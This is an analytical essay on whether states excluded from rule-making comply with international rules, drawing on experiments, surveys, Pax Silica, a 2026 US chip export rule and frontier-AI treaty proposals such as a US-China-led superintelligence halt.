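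None of the enforcers had a vote of their own, but 28 of the 46 in the main comparison gave up points to punish. Having no say in a rule evidently does not stop people from enforcing it, at least when they have to give up little to do so. The enforcers started each round with 153 points and could spend at most 27. A government that runs an export-control office or gives up a trading partner sacrifices proportionately far more.

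Nordhaus's model of a climate club assumes that punished countries do not retaliate. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested how people react when they can, using a version of his club with 315 students in Bologna. A small, a medium and a large player repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a common pool. They could also join a treaty that committed them to contribute if at least one other player joined, and to punish anyone who did not contribute. A player gave up one point to punish another, who lost two points if large, five if medium and eight if small, much as tariffs hurt small economies more. Punished players could retaliate on the same terms.

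The club raised the contribution rate from 44% to 56%, a marginally significant increase (p = 0.07), but average earnings fell from 14.8 to 13.7 points a round because punishment and retaliation used up more points than the extra cooperation produced. About 60% of the players who refused to contribute chose in advance to retaliate if anyone punished them. The small player lost the most, earning 12.8 points with the club and 15.3 without it, while the large player earned about the same in both cases. Anyone could join the club, so the experiment tests sanctions against the unwilling but not how players would respond if the club refused to admit them.

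### What the public thinks of bodies that leave states out

Even if governments comply, a rule may be fragile if the public thinks the body behind it has no right to make rules. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 their confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. Before answering, most read a short favourable description of the body, while a control group read nothing. The table shows how much each kind of description raised confidence, averaged over the three ratings.

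| What the description mentioned | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decision-making | 0.256 |

An equal say had the smallest effect, which was significant overall but not for any of the three subjects separately. No description had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's climate work. Nobody in the survey read that a body had shut their country out, and people usually react more strongly to bad news than to good, so the survey may not show that the public cares more about openness and results than about who has a vote. Dellmuth and colleagues also cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that international organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they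 give powerful states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, tested public support for climate clubs with a conjoint experiment on nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Respondents judged hypothetical agreements whose features varied at random. Small clubs tended to get little support, but some designs were more popular, especially those that combined members-only benefits with sanctions against non-members. This is a problem for anyone who wants a club to look legitimate to both members and outsiders, because the features that win over voters in member states are the ones outsiders complain about.

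People who work on climate policy seem to dislike clubs too. Matthias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi collected nearly a thousand questionnaires from governmental and non-governmental participants at climate conferences. According to Linköping University, they found weak support for clubs in every part of the world and a preference for forums like the UN climate convention. These respondents are closer to real decision-makers than students are, but they are probably more attached to UN talks than most people because they attend them.

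Club members may also fear that their own voters will turn against a costly rule if other countries ignore it. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer report a survey experiment that gave about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States different information about other countries' behaviour. They concluded that other countries' failures to meet their commitments would probably not erode support for the climate agreement. Those countries belonged to the agreement, however, and voters might judge defiant outsiders more harshly.

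### Students, citizens and distrusted governments

Students in the Brown experiment each decided alone, within minutes, and earned about $25, whereas a government needs a parliament to pass a law, a budget to pay for it and an agency to carry it out. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that their results may be most useful for small settings such as villages and firms. Surveys measure compliance even less directly, because a citizen who loses a quarter of a point of confidence in the UN has not broken any rule and may never influence a government that does.

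We can also learn little about outlaw states from these experiments, since none of them took away a vote because of how someone had behaved. The computer at Brown overruled people at random, the inheritors in Bonn came later, and Apffelstaedt and Freundt excluded people for being poor. Someone who loses a vote for being untrustworthy might react differently. They might resent the insult and comply less, or try to earn the vote back, as Japan did when it rebuilt its courts to meet the standard of civilisation.

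Researchers could test this with a small change to the Brown design. They could let students play ten rounds, identify those who had cooperated least, and take the vote from half of them at random, telling them why. Both halves would then play under the same fine, imposed by the computer. These students would probably go on cooperating little, but that would be equally true of both halves, so any difference between them would come from the exclusion.

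## The American-led AI coalition and the states outside it

Governments are now deciding how much say other countries should have in rules for frontier AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to write common rules and draw other countries in by controlling the supply of chips. The coalition the United States has actually built includes monarchies and deals mainly with supply chains. Separately, an export rule the American government wrote alone puts pressure on data centres worldwide to check who their customers are.

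### Amodei's proposal

Amodei bases *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) on the expectation that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it urgent that the most powerful countries be democracies.

Members of his coalition would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to keep both from adversaries. They would coordinate the safety rules he proposes for the United States, which would require independent testers to examine the most powerful models before release and let governments block dangerous ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Members would also defend each other and spread AI's economic benefits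 among themselves. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

The first members would be "ideologically aligned democracies". Countries with less in common could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join but does not predict it. If some regimes remain committed to repression, he wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" them.

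Like Nordhaus's climate club, the coalition would grow by penalizing countries that stay out. The club's tariff on nonmembers serves its purpose only if it persuades them to join, but withholding chips also keeps coalition members ahead of their rivals in AI. Members would therefore have a reason to continue withholding chips from a rival even if it offered to meet their standards.

Amodei does not say who would judge whether an applicant qualified, or whether later members could change the standards. He is also inconsistent about who would go without chips, naming everyone outside the coalition in one place and adversaries in another. The difference matters to a country like Kenya, which is not an adversary but might not be an early member.

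### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 about a dozen technology executives had a closed lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in France. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, two anonymous sources who knew about the discussions told the American broadcaster CNBC that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Only one of them said that Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components that excluded China. That source did not attribute the exclusion of China to Hassabis.

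Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed "an international forum" that would set globally accepted standards for testing AI, analyse its capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. OpenAI's summary of his remarks excluded no country, so China could presumably take part. The United States might still lead such a forum. An OpenAI executive said that other leaders at the lunch had accepted that the United States could lead on standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that it could lead a coalition.

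Nothing binding followed. The G7 has discussed AI regularly since 2023 and has produced principles and codes of conduct, but no enforceable rules.

Five days before the lunch, the American government had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models because of a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide to comply, so customers in allied countries lost them too. Members of an American-led coalition would risk losing access in the same way unless the coalition's rules also restrained the United States.

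### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that on 12 December 2025 the United States signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, a technology coalition, with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that officials described it as a way to unite countries that are home to the world's most advanced technology companies. As in the Financial Action Task Force, membership seems to depend more on a country's importance to the industry than on how it governs itself.

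Ten more countries joined the coalition in one week of June 2026, and nearly three dozen signed a separate declaration on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The AI declaration's signatories promised to favour growth over strict regulation, nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for that month. The European Commission signed the coalition's founding declaration on behalf of the European Union, and its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presented this mainly as a way to strengthen supply chains.

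On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The EU did not sign. Qatar and the Emirates are hereditary monarchies, so the group is not the league of democracies that Amodei or the Princeton scholars had in mind.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's text, which calls AI "super intelligence", the American government's preferred term. The signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also agree to protect sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge needed to make it, whose theft or "acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a military advantage or undue economic leverage.

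The signatories name no country and do not define "hostile actors". An outside state would not know how to avoid the label, and the governments applying it could use their own judgment, as under the standard of civilisation.

The declaration also provides for working groups. The five proposed so far would cover:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
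- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reported in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that officials at the signing discussed what these groups could deliver within six months.

The agreement is much more about supply-chain security than about the safety of AI models. It contains nothing on how to test a model before release or what to do if a developer loses control of one. It comes closest when it mentions the "misuse" of sensitive technologies. The group on security and resilience might take up such questions later.

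The declaration places no duties on outsiders and hardly any on its signatories. But the signatories reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, and American export controls have the longest reach of those policies.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November, the day after the signing, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on advanced chips. Since 2022, China has been unable to import the best American AI chips freely, but Chinese companies could legally rent them in data centres elsewhere. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says the rule is designed to close that route.

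According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The restricted places are Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts as restricted if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

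The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. This is about the combined power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Chile rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and another 300 to a Chilean start-up that is training a model for the same company. Together the 800 chips provide about 12.8 million units, which is over the limit. Splitting them between two linked sites would not bring the total under the limit, because BIS counts linked sites together.

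If the data centre's operator then orders more chips, the seller has to ask how the operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses to answer, it will have trouble buying the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS then presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use, so the seller needs a licence. The law professor Liu Han-Wei summed up the effect in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*: "Knowing your customer becomes a condition of access to the hardware."

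Banks do similar checks on their customers under the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendations, but their own parliaments have passed the laws that require them. The Chilean operator would be investigating its customers for a foreign government without Chile's legislature having to vote on it. This is the clearest example so far of outsiders enforcing an AI rule they did not write.

The rule also covers chips that data centre operators already own. An operator that starts renting them to a restricted company above the limit needs an American licence. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get one. A buyer that accepts a condition to get chips has at least consented to it, but an operator that bought its chips in 2025 could not have considered this condition beforehand.

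BIS also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports go to the government. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their chips made.

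Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had all signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, but signing did not exempt them. Hours after the announcement, Singapore's ministries said they were still studying the details, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. But he offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore and promised to act against businesses that use the country to evade such controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

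Malaysia went further. Its second finance minister said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that it suspects of diverting chips to China, and six related entities. Malaysia's trade ministry then instructed its investment agency to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The government was helping to enforce a foreign blacklist even though it disputed one detail, saying that only two of the three entities listed as Malaysian were Malaysian.

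Malaysia has a lot to protect. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that in the worst case the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or more blacklisting. Malaysia's response is therefore poor evidence that it considers the rule legitimate. It is also too early to tell how many operators will turn Chinese customers away.

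In 2025 China warned companies that applying American restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei's chips could break Chinese law, according to the consultants Steven Okun and Noemie Viterale in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. If China takes the same view of the new American rule, one government could penalise a data centre for obeying the other.

Under the rule, Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. So a Malaysian operator may have to turn away a customer that an American competitor could accept. This difference and the exemption for companies with American headquarters make it harder to defend the rule purely on security grounds.

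Other governments had little chance to change the rule before it took effect. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months afterwards. The World Trade Organization's judges faulted the United States for a similar order of events in the shrimp case. However, that case concerned imports and the environment, and trade law has a separate exception for national security.

### Arguments against a closed coalition

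Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, replied to Amodei a few days before the Évian lunch in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). He agrees that governments should be able to stop dangerous models, but argues that a closed coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy.

He says verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including countries that the members do not trust. A coalition without China would have no obvious way to test models that Chinese companies are still developing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, unintentionally supported this point when he said that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

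Inviting China would not guarantee access either. Ryan acknowledges that talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start designing AI inspections early, but it is equally grounds for expecting any broad agreement on inspections to take many years.

On legitimacy, Ryan argues that those expected to comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them, which is close to the all-subjected principle. He points out that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's plan for the coalition, as possible recipients of its benefits. Yet many of them are especially exposed to AI's risks, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer systems are poorly defended. This complaint is more persuasive than any on China's behalf, because most of these countries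 have threatened nobody and so have done nothing to forfeit a say.

Ryan's preferred model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which he says were designed for rivals as well as friends. The example only partly supports him, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of that treaty and kept their own weapons. It suggests that rivals can agree on inspections that apply mainly to other countries, which offers little reassurance to states outside the coalition.

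He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries central to setting standards. Arms control experts would help design the inspections. A body broader than any one coalition would then have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. That authority looks out of reach for now, because it would let outsiders restrict American models. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

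China objects to exclusive groups as such. The day after the signing in San Francisco, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity. She added that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Pax Silica was launched, the State Department had said that it was not meant to isolate any one country. China has itself kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for ten years, so it does not apply Mao's principle consistently, though the principle could still be right.

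### The replies

Defenders of a coalition can argue that a few governments that already agree should be able to act sooner than 193 that do not. Speed matters if, as Amodei thinks, AI is advancing far faster than legislatures can act. The record so far gives this argument little support. After eleven months, Pax Silica had produced declarations and a proposal for working groups. The chip rule was the measure with immediate force, and one government wrote it, so speed is a better argument for acting alone than for acting in a coalition.

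A second reply is that governments with shared values will more easily agree on standards and trust each other to keep them. But the likely members of Amodei's coalition disagree about the standards that matter most to him. He wants mandatory tests, Trump rejects international controls, and the EU has already passed its own AI law. At present they share a wish to protect chips and supply chains.

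The reply about repression is better. Amodei warns of surveillance that could infer the private details of every citizen's life, and of automated drone armies that would carry out orders human soldiers might refuse. If a government is likely to use AI in these ways, other countries have a good reason not to sell it AI chips, and they do not need its consent to withhold them.

Refusing to sell does not justify everything the United States now asks of third countries. BIS's rule applies to all large Chinese customers, even those without links to the police or army, but exempts systems that only recommend products and content. Since January 2026, the United States has also been willing to license sales of the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, to China itself. A Malaysian official could reasonably ask why the country's data centres must be so strict with customers the American government is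 willing to sell to.

### Forums open to more countries

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization that would probably be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials have promoted the organization especially to developing countries, promising to share technology and help train people. It could give those countries a seat that Pax Silica does not offer, but as founder and host, China might have the same sort of influence over the agenda that the United States has in its own coalition.

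The United Nations lets more states take part but has less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all UN members. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither can make binding rules, and the panel does not cover military AI. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 countries voted in favour.

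*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, counted which countries took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none.

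These figures predate Pax Silica, so the number of countries in none of the main initiatives may now be lower. The number would fall to zero if the UN dialogue were counted, since every UN member may attend. But a country can attend every year and still have no influence over American export rules or the tests that AI companies use.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has meanwhile obtained direct talks with the United States. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump did not intend to share the technology, telling reporters "I'm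 not looking to open it up" because the United States was leading.

By mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Bessent said the two sides would use a summit in Shenzhen that month to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA. If they share testing methods, China will get more from the United States on model safety than the San Francisco Declaration gives its signatories.

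Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the new commitment does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, and neither government has explained how it would work.

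The United States is consulting China because Chinese AI could do it serious harm, not because China has met any coalition's standards. China and India gained influence over the ozone treaty for much the same reason. In Simpson's terms, American officials treat China almost as an outlaw when they set chip controls and as a great power when they worry about a crisis. Malaysia and Singapore have also had talks with American officials since November, but these are about how to apply a rule Washington had already issued.

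## Treaty proposals for frontier AI and their terms for non-members

The American chip rule of November 2026 reaches data centres in Chile and Malaysia because the US government controls who can buy the best AI chips. Several researchers have designed agreements that would give similar power to a larger group of states. Under these plans, a state that stayed out could lose export markets or its supply of chips, and under the harshest plan it could have its data centres bombed. None of the plans is in force, so their terms for outsiders are still easy to change.

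### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To pass, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into its law and show that its regulators could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to those countries.

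Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. If American officials find that a country does not meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United States can bar its airlines. But almost every country is a member, so few have to follow standards they had no part in setting.

Trager and colleagues also want a core group of experts and governments, including some from countries without frontier AI, to work out the details of the design with input from all UN members. The board would include countries with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society. Some seats could go to the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats for leading nuclear states. Certification would give a country market access but not a board seat. The country might still be unable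 to import chips, because exporting countries would probably keep applying other tests.

Each certified country would enforce the import ban through its own laws. Governments often fail to punish those who break international rules, because each would prefer someone else to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification, so that governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. A small state that wanted to keep its export markets would then have to stop buying from an uncertified neighbour, even if it thought the neighbour's rules were good enough.

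The ban would also be much broader today than in 2023, because more than a billion people now use AI and companies use it in work unrelated to selling AI. A Brazilian furniture maker that designed a chair with a model trained in an uncertified country could lose its foreign customers, even if Brazil was certified. Yet customs officers could not tell from the chair which model had helped to design it. A ban limited to AI products and services would be easier to enforce and would do less harm to bystanders.

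Trager and colleagues argue that trade law would probably allow the restrictions, because it has exceptions for health and national security and favours rules based on international standards. A government might still have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available, which could be difficult under a scheme that certifies whole countries. The United States lost the case over its shrimp ban in 1998 partly because the ban shut out careful producers in uncertified countries, and careful AI developers in such countries would have the same complaint.

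The plan is fairly generous to poor countries. A government without its own technical regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, and would only have to supply the legal penalties. A similar service would have helped the many states that still lack the export controls Resolution 1540 requires.

A smaller group of countries could start its own scheme while the global talks continued. Trager and colleagues think this might encourage a broad agreement by giving the group a fallback. A club could also act sooner and share secrets more freely, but they accept that other states would see it as less legitimate and comply less. Lewis Ho, who co-wrote the proposal, warned with other colleagues in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that a club formed early may find it hard to enlist members later. China and India were hard to enlist in the ozone treaty until its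 terms changed, and an AI club may need to leave its own terms open to change.

### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips, instead of general trade, as the incentive for countries to comply. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would write safeguards for frontier AI and check that countries follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, supplier countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries found compliant.

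Few countries would have to sign for the agreement to work, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restrictions would cover only about one in 400,000 chips, so a non-member could still buy ordinary computers and phones. But it could not evade the ban by stockpiling AI chips, because each generation becomes outdated within a few years.

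If an excluded state met the safeguards, the suppliers could reassess it and restore its access. The suppliers would also have to follow the safeguards. In that respect the agreement is more even-handed than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear powers.

The proposal's main weakness is that a country like Saudi Arabia might have to qualify for chips under safeguards it had no part in writing. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, and to grow out of cooperation between their AI safety institutes. Belfield concedes that critics could call this an unfair hierarchy, but replies that American export controls already affect the whole chip market and that the agreement would at least give China a way to get those controls loosened. This reply was stronger in 2024, before the United States became willing to license fairly advanced chips to China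 without any such agreement.

Belfield suggests building chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. This is meant to deter smuggling, but suppliers could also use it to shut down chips that a customer had paid for, which would give buyers another reason for caution. In a related design, chips would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. Outsiders would have a real veto if the suppliers' own training runs needed their approval, but nobody has offered them that power.

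A country that accepted every safeguard in order to buy the newest chips could also lose access to them later. In the same paper, Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would share the cost of the largest training runs. The American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, which could leave if they were unhappy. The partnership would exclude rivals because of the risk of espionage, though it might share some information to reassure them. If the partnership went well, chip companies could eventually sell their newest chips only to it, and other buyers would get them once it had moved on to the next generation.

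Belfield ranks the partnership as more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country, because several elected governments would be responsible for it. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, since Kenya would have no vote in any of the three. Belfield leaves any bargaining power poorer countries might have to later research.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people can build it safely. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Amodei and Belfield would keep China out of their coalitions, but under this draft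 treaty China and the United States would at first be the only members of the governing Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. The outsiders would mostly be smaller states.

The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members must also keep any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared building that inspectors can monitor.

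Joining would not give a state much say. Only the Council can amend the treaty, and its amendments take effect for every member. Members outside the Council can recommend changes, attend a review conference every three years and join Council debates if invited. The Council could admit more states, but the draft has no criteria for a seat, and Scher and colleagues expect bargaining power to decide who gets one. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from two foreign governments unless it got an exemption, which the treaty allows for uses such as medicine.

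The two founders would also be hard to hold to the rules. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so either founder could block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence services to watch each other. Most smaller members have no comparable services and would have to trust the two rivals not to agree to relax the rules for themselves.

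### The draft treaty's terms for non-members

A state that did not sign the treaty would lose most of its access to AI hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in ordinary smartphones.

Researchers in a non-member state could at first still rent computing power from members, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access too. In 2025 they could argue that using existing models did not seem to bring superintelligence much closer. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so members would probably be less willing to leave that access open.

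The draft encourages members to help each other monitor non-members and allows them to use force as a last resort. Suppose Indonesia stays out and a company there trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft assumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. A member with credible evidence of the run could sabotage the data centre, seize its chips or bomb it. Unless the matter was urgent, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

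Force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and may not annex territory or try to change the government. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and helps prevent misuse. But Indonesia could not use the treaty's dispute procedure, which gives an accused member five days to explain itself. The Council would review the attack afterwards, though it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

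Existing law gives little support to these terms, because Indonesia has not consented to them. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they could not waive Indonesia's right to defend itself. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait for an armed attack. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent, and a training run smaller than one DeepSeek completed in 2024 would hardly meet that requirement.

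A binding resolution of the UN Security Council could lawfully impose the limits on every UN member. The Council's ten elected members would also have a vote, but Britain, France or Russia could veto the resolution.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and accept that members might still use force against it.

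Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might remain outside the treaty even if it agreed with every article, because its dispute with China makes signing difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The halt would then depend on Taiwan's compliance, even though Taiwan would have no vote.

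### Votes for companies and a middle-power project

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank SCSP, proposes a much less coercive body. The forum would be based on the G20, a group of large economies, and would write standards that are not legally binding. Members would review each other's regulators, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do, and businesses might avoid countries that did badly in these reviews. SCSP would seek China's participation, partly to keep it from organising a rival group.

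Companies whose AI exceeded a set computing threshold would vote alongside governments. Governments together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each government's share would depend on how many such companies it hosted, with a minimum of one vote. If 40 companies qualified, half of them American, the companies would have 40 votes and governments 80. If 16 governments hosted no qualifying company, they would get one vote each, and the United States would get half of the remaining 64. The American government and companies would then hold 52 of the 120 votes between them.

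A state outside the G20 could gain a vote by becoming home to a large enough model. This would give governments a reason to promote the kind of AI the forum is meant to control. The board seats that Trager's group would reserve for leading AI states would create a weaker form of the same incentive.

Middle powers could also depend less on the United States and China by developing frontier AI together, as researchers at Oxford have proposed. Belfield considers something similar as a fallback for American allies. The Netherlands and East Asia could contribute their part of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada could provide researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia could supply cheap electricity. The plan may not be credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, but the possibility alone might win allies better terms in an American project. The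 plan would do much less for countries without chips, researchers or spare electricity.

### The argument from global danger

The best reason for binding states that have not agreed is that a single unregulated developer could endanger everyone. One failure with superintelligence anywhere might be enough to kill everyone, whereas a country that stayed outside the ozone treaty only reduced the benefit of other countries' cuts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. No government has a right to expose the rest of the world to such a risk, whether or not it has signed a treaty.

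This is a strong argument for restraint if the danger is real. Lefkowitz lets countries avoid many common rules by limiting their dealings with each other, but even he could not let them avoid this one, because the harm would cross every border. Experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But people do not need certainty to stop a neighbour from storing explosives, and a chance well below 10% would justify stopping a few very large training runs. It would not justify everything in the draft, because the danger from a medium-sized medical model or a shipment of phone processors is far less clear.

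The argument also applies most strongly to the United States and China, which would write the rules. If states lost their say by creating the danger, these two would lose theirs first, because their companies are the closest to building superintelligence. Kenya and Paraguay have done almost nothing to create the danger.

The argument also doesn't show that outsiders should have no part in drafting. Stopping a dangerous training run in Indonesia may be urgent, but denying Indonesia a vote on which medical uses to exempt or when the halt should end makes nobody safer. Those decisions affect every country, and reasonable governments could disagree about them.

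Scher and colleagues defend the Council's small size by arguing that it can change the rules quickly. Their draft weakens this argument because it lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days, during which a larger council could debate it.

A better defence is that neither the United States nor China would join a treaty under which others could outvote it, and that a halt without them would be useless. That is a good reason to give both a veto, but it doesn't justify keeping all other states off the Council. The UN Security Council has both permanent members with vetoes and elected members without them.

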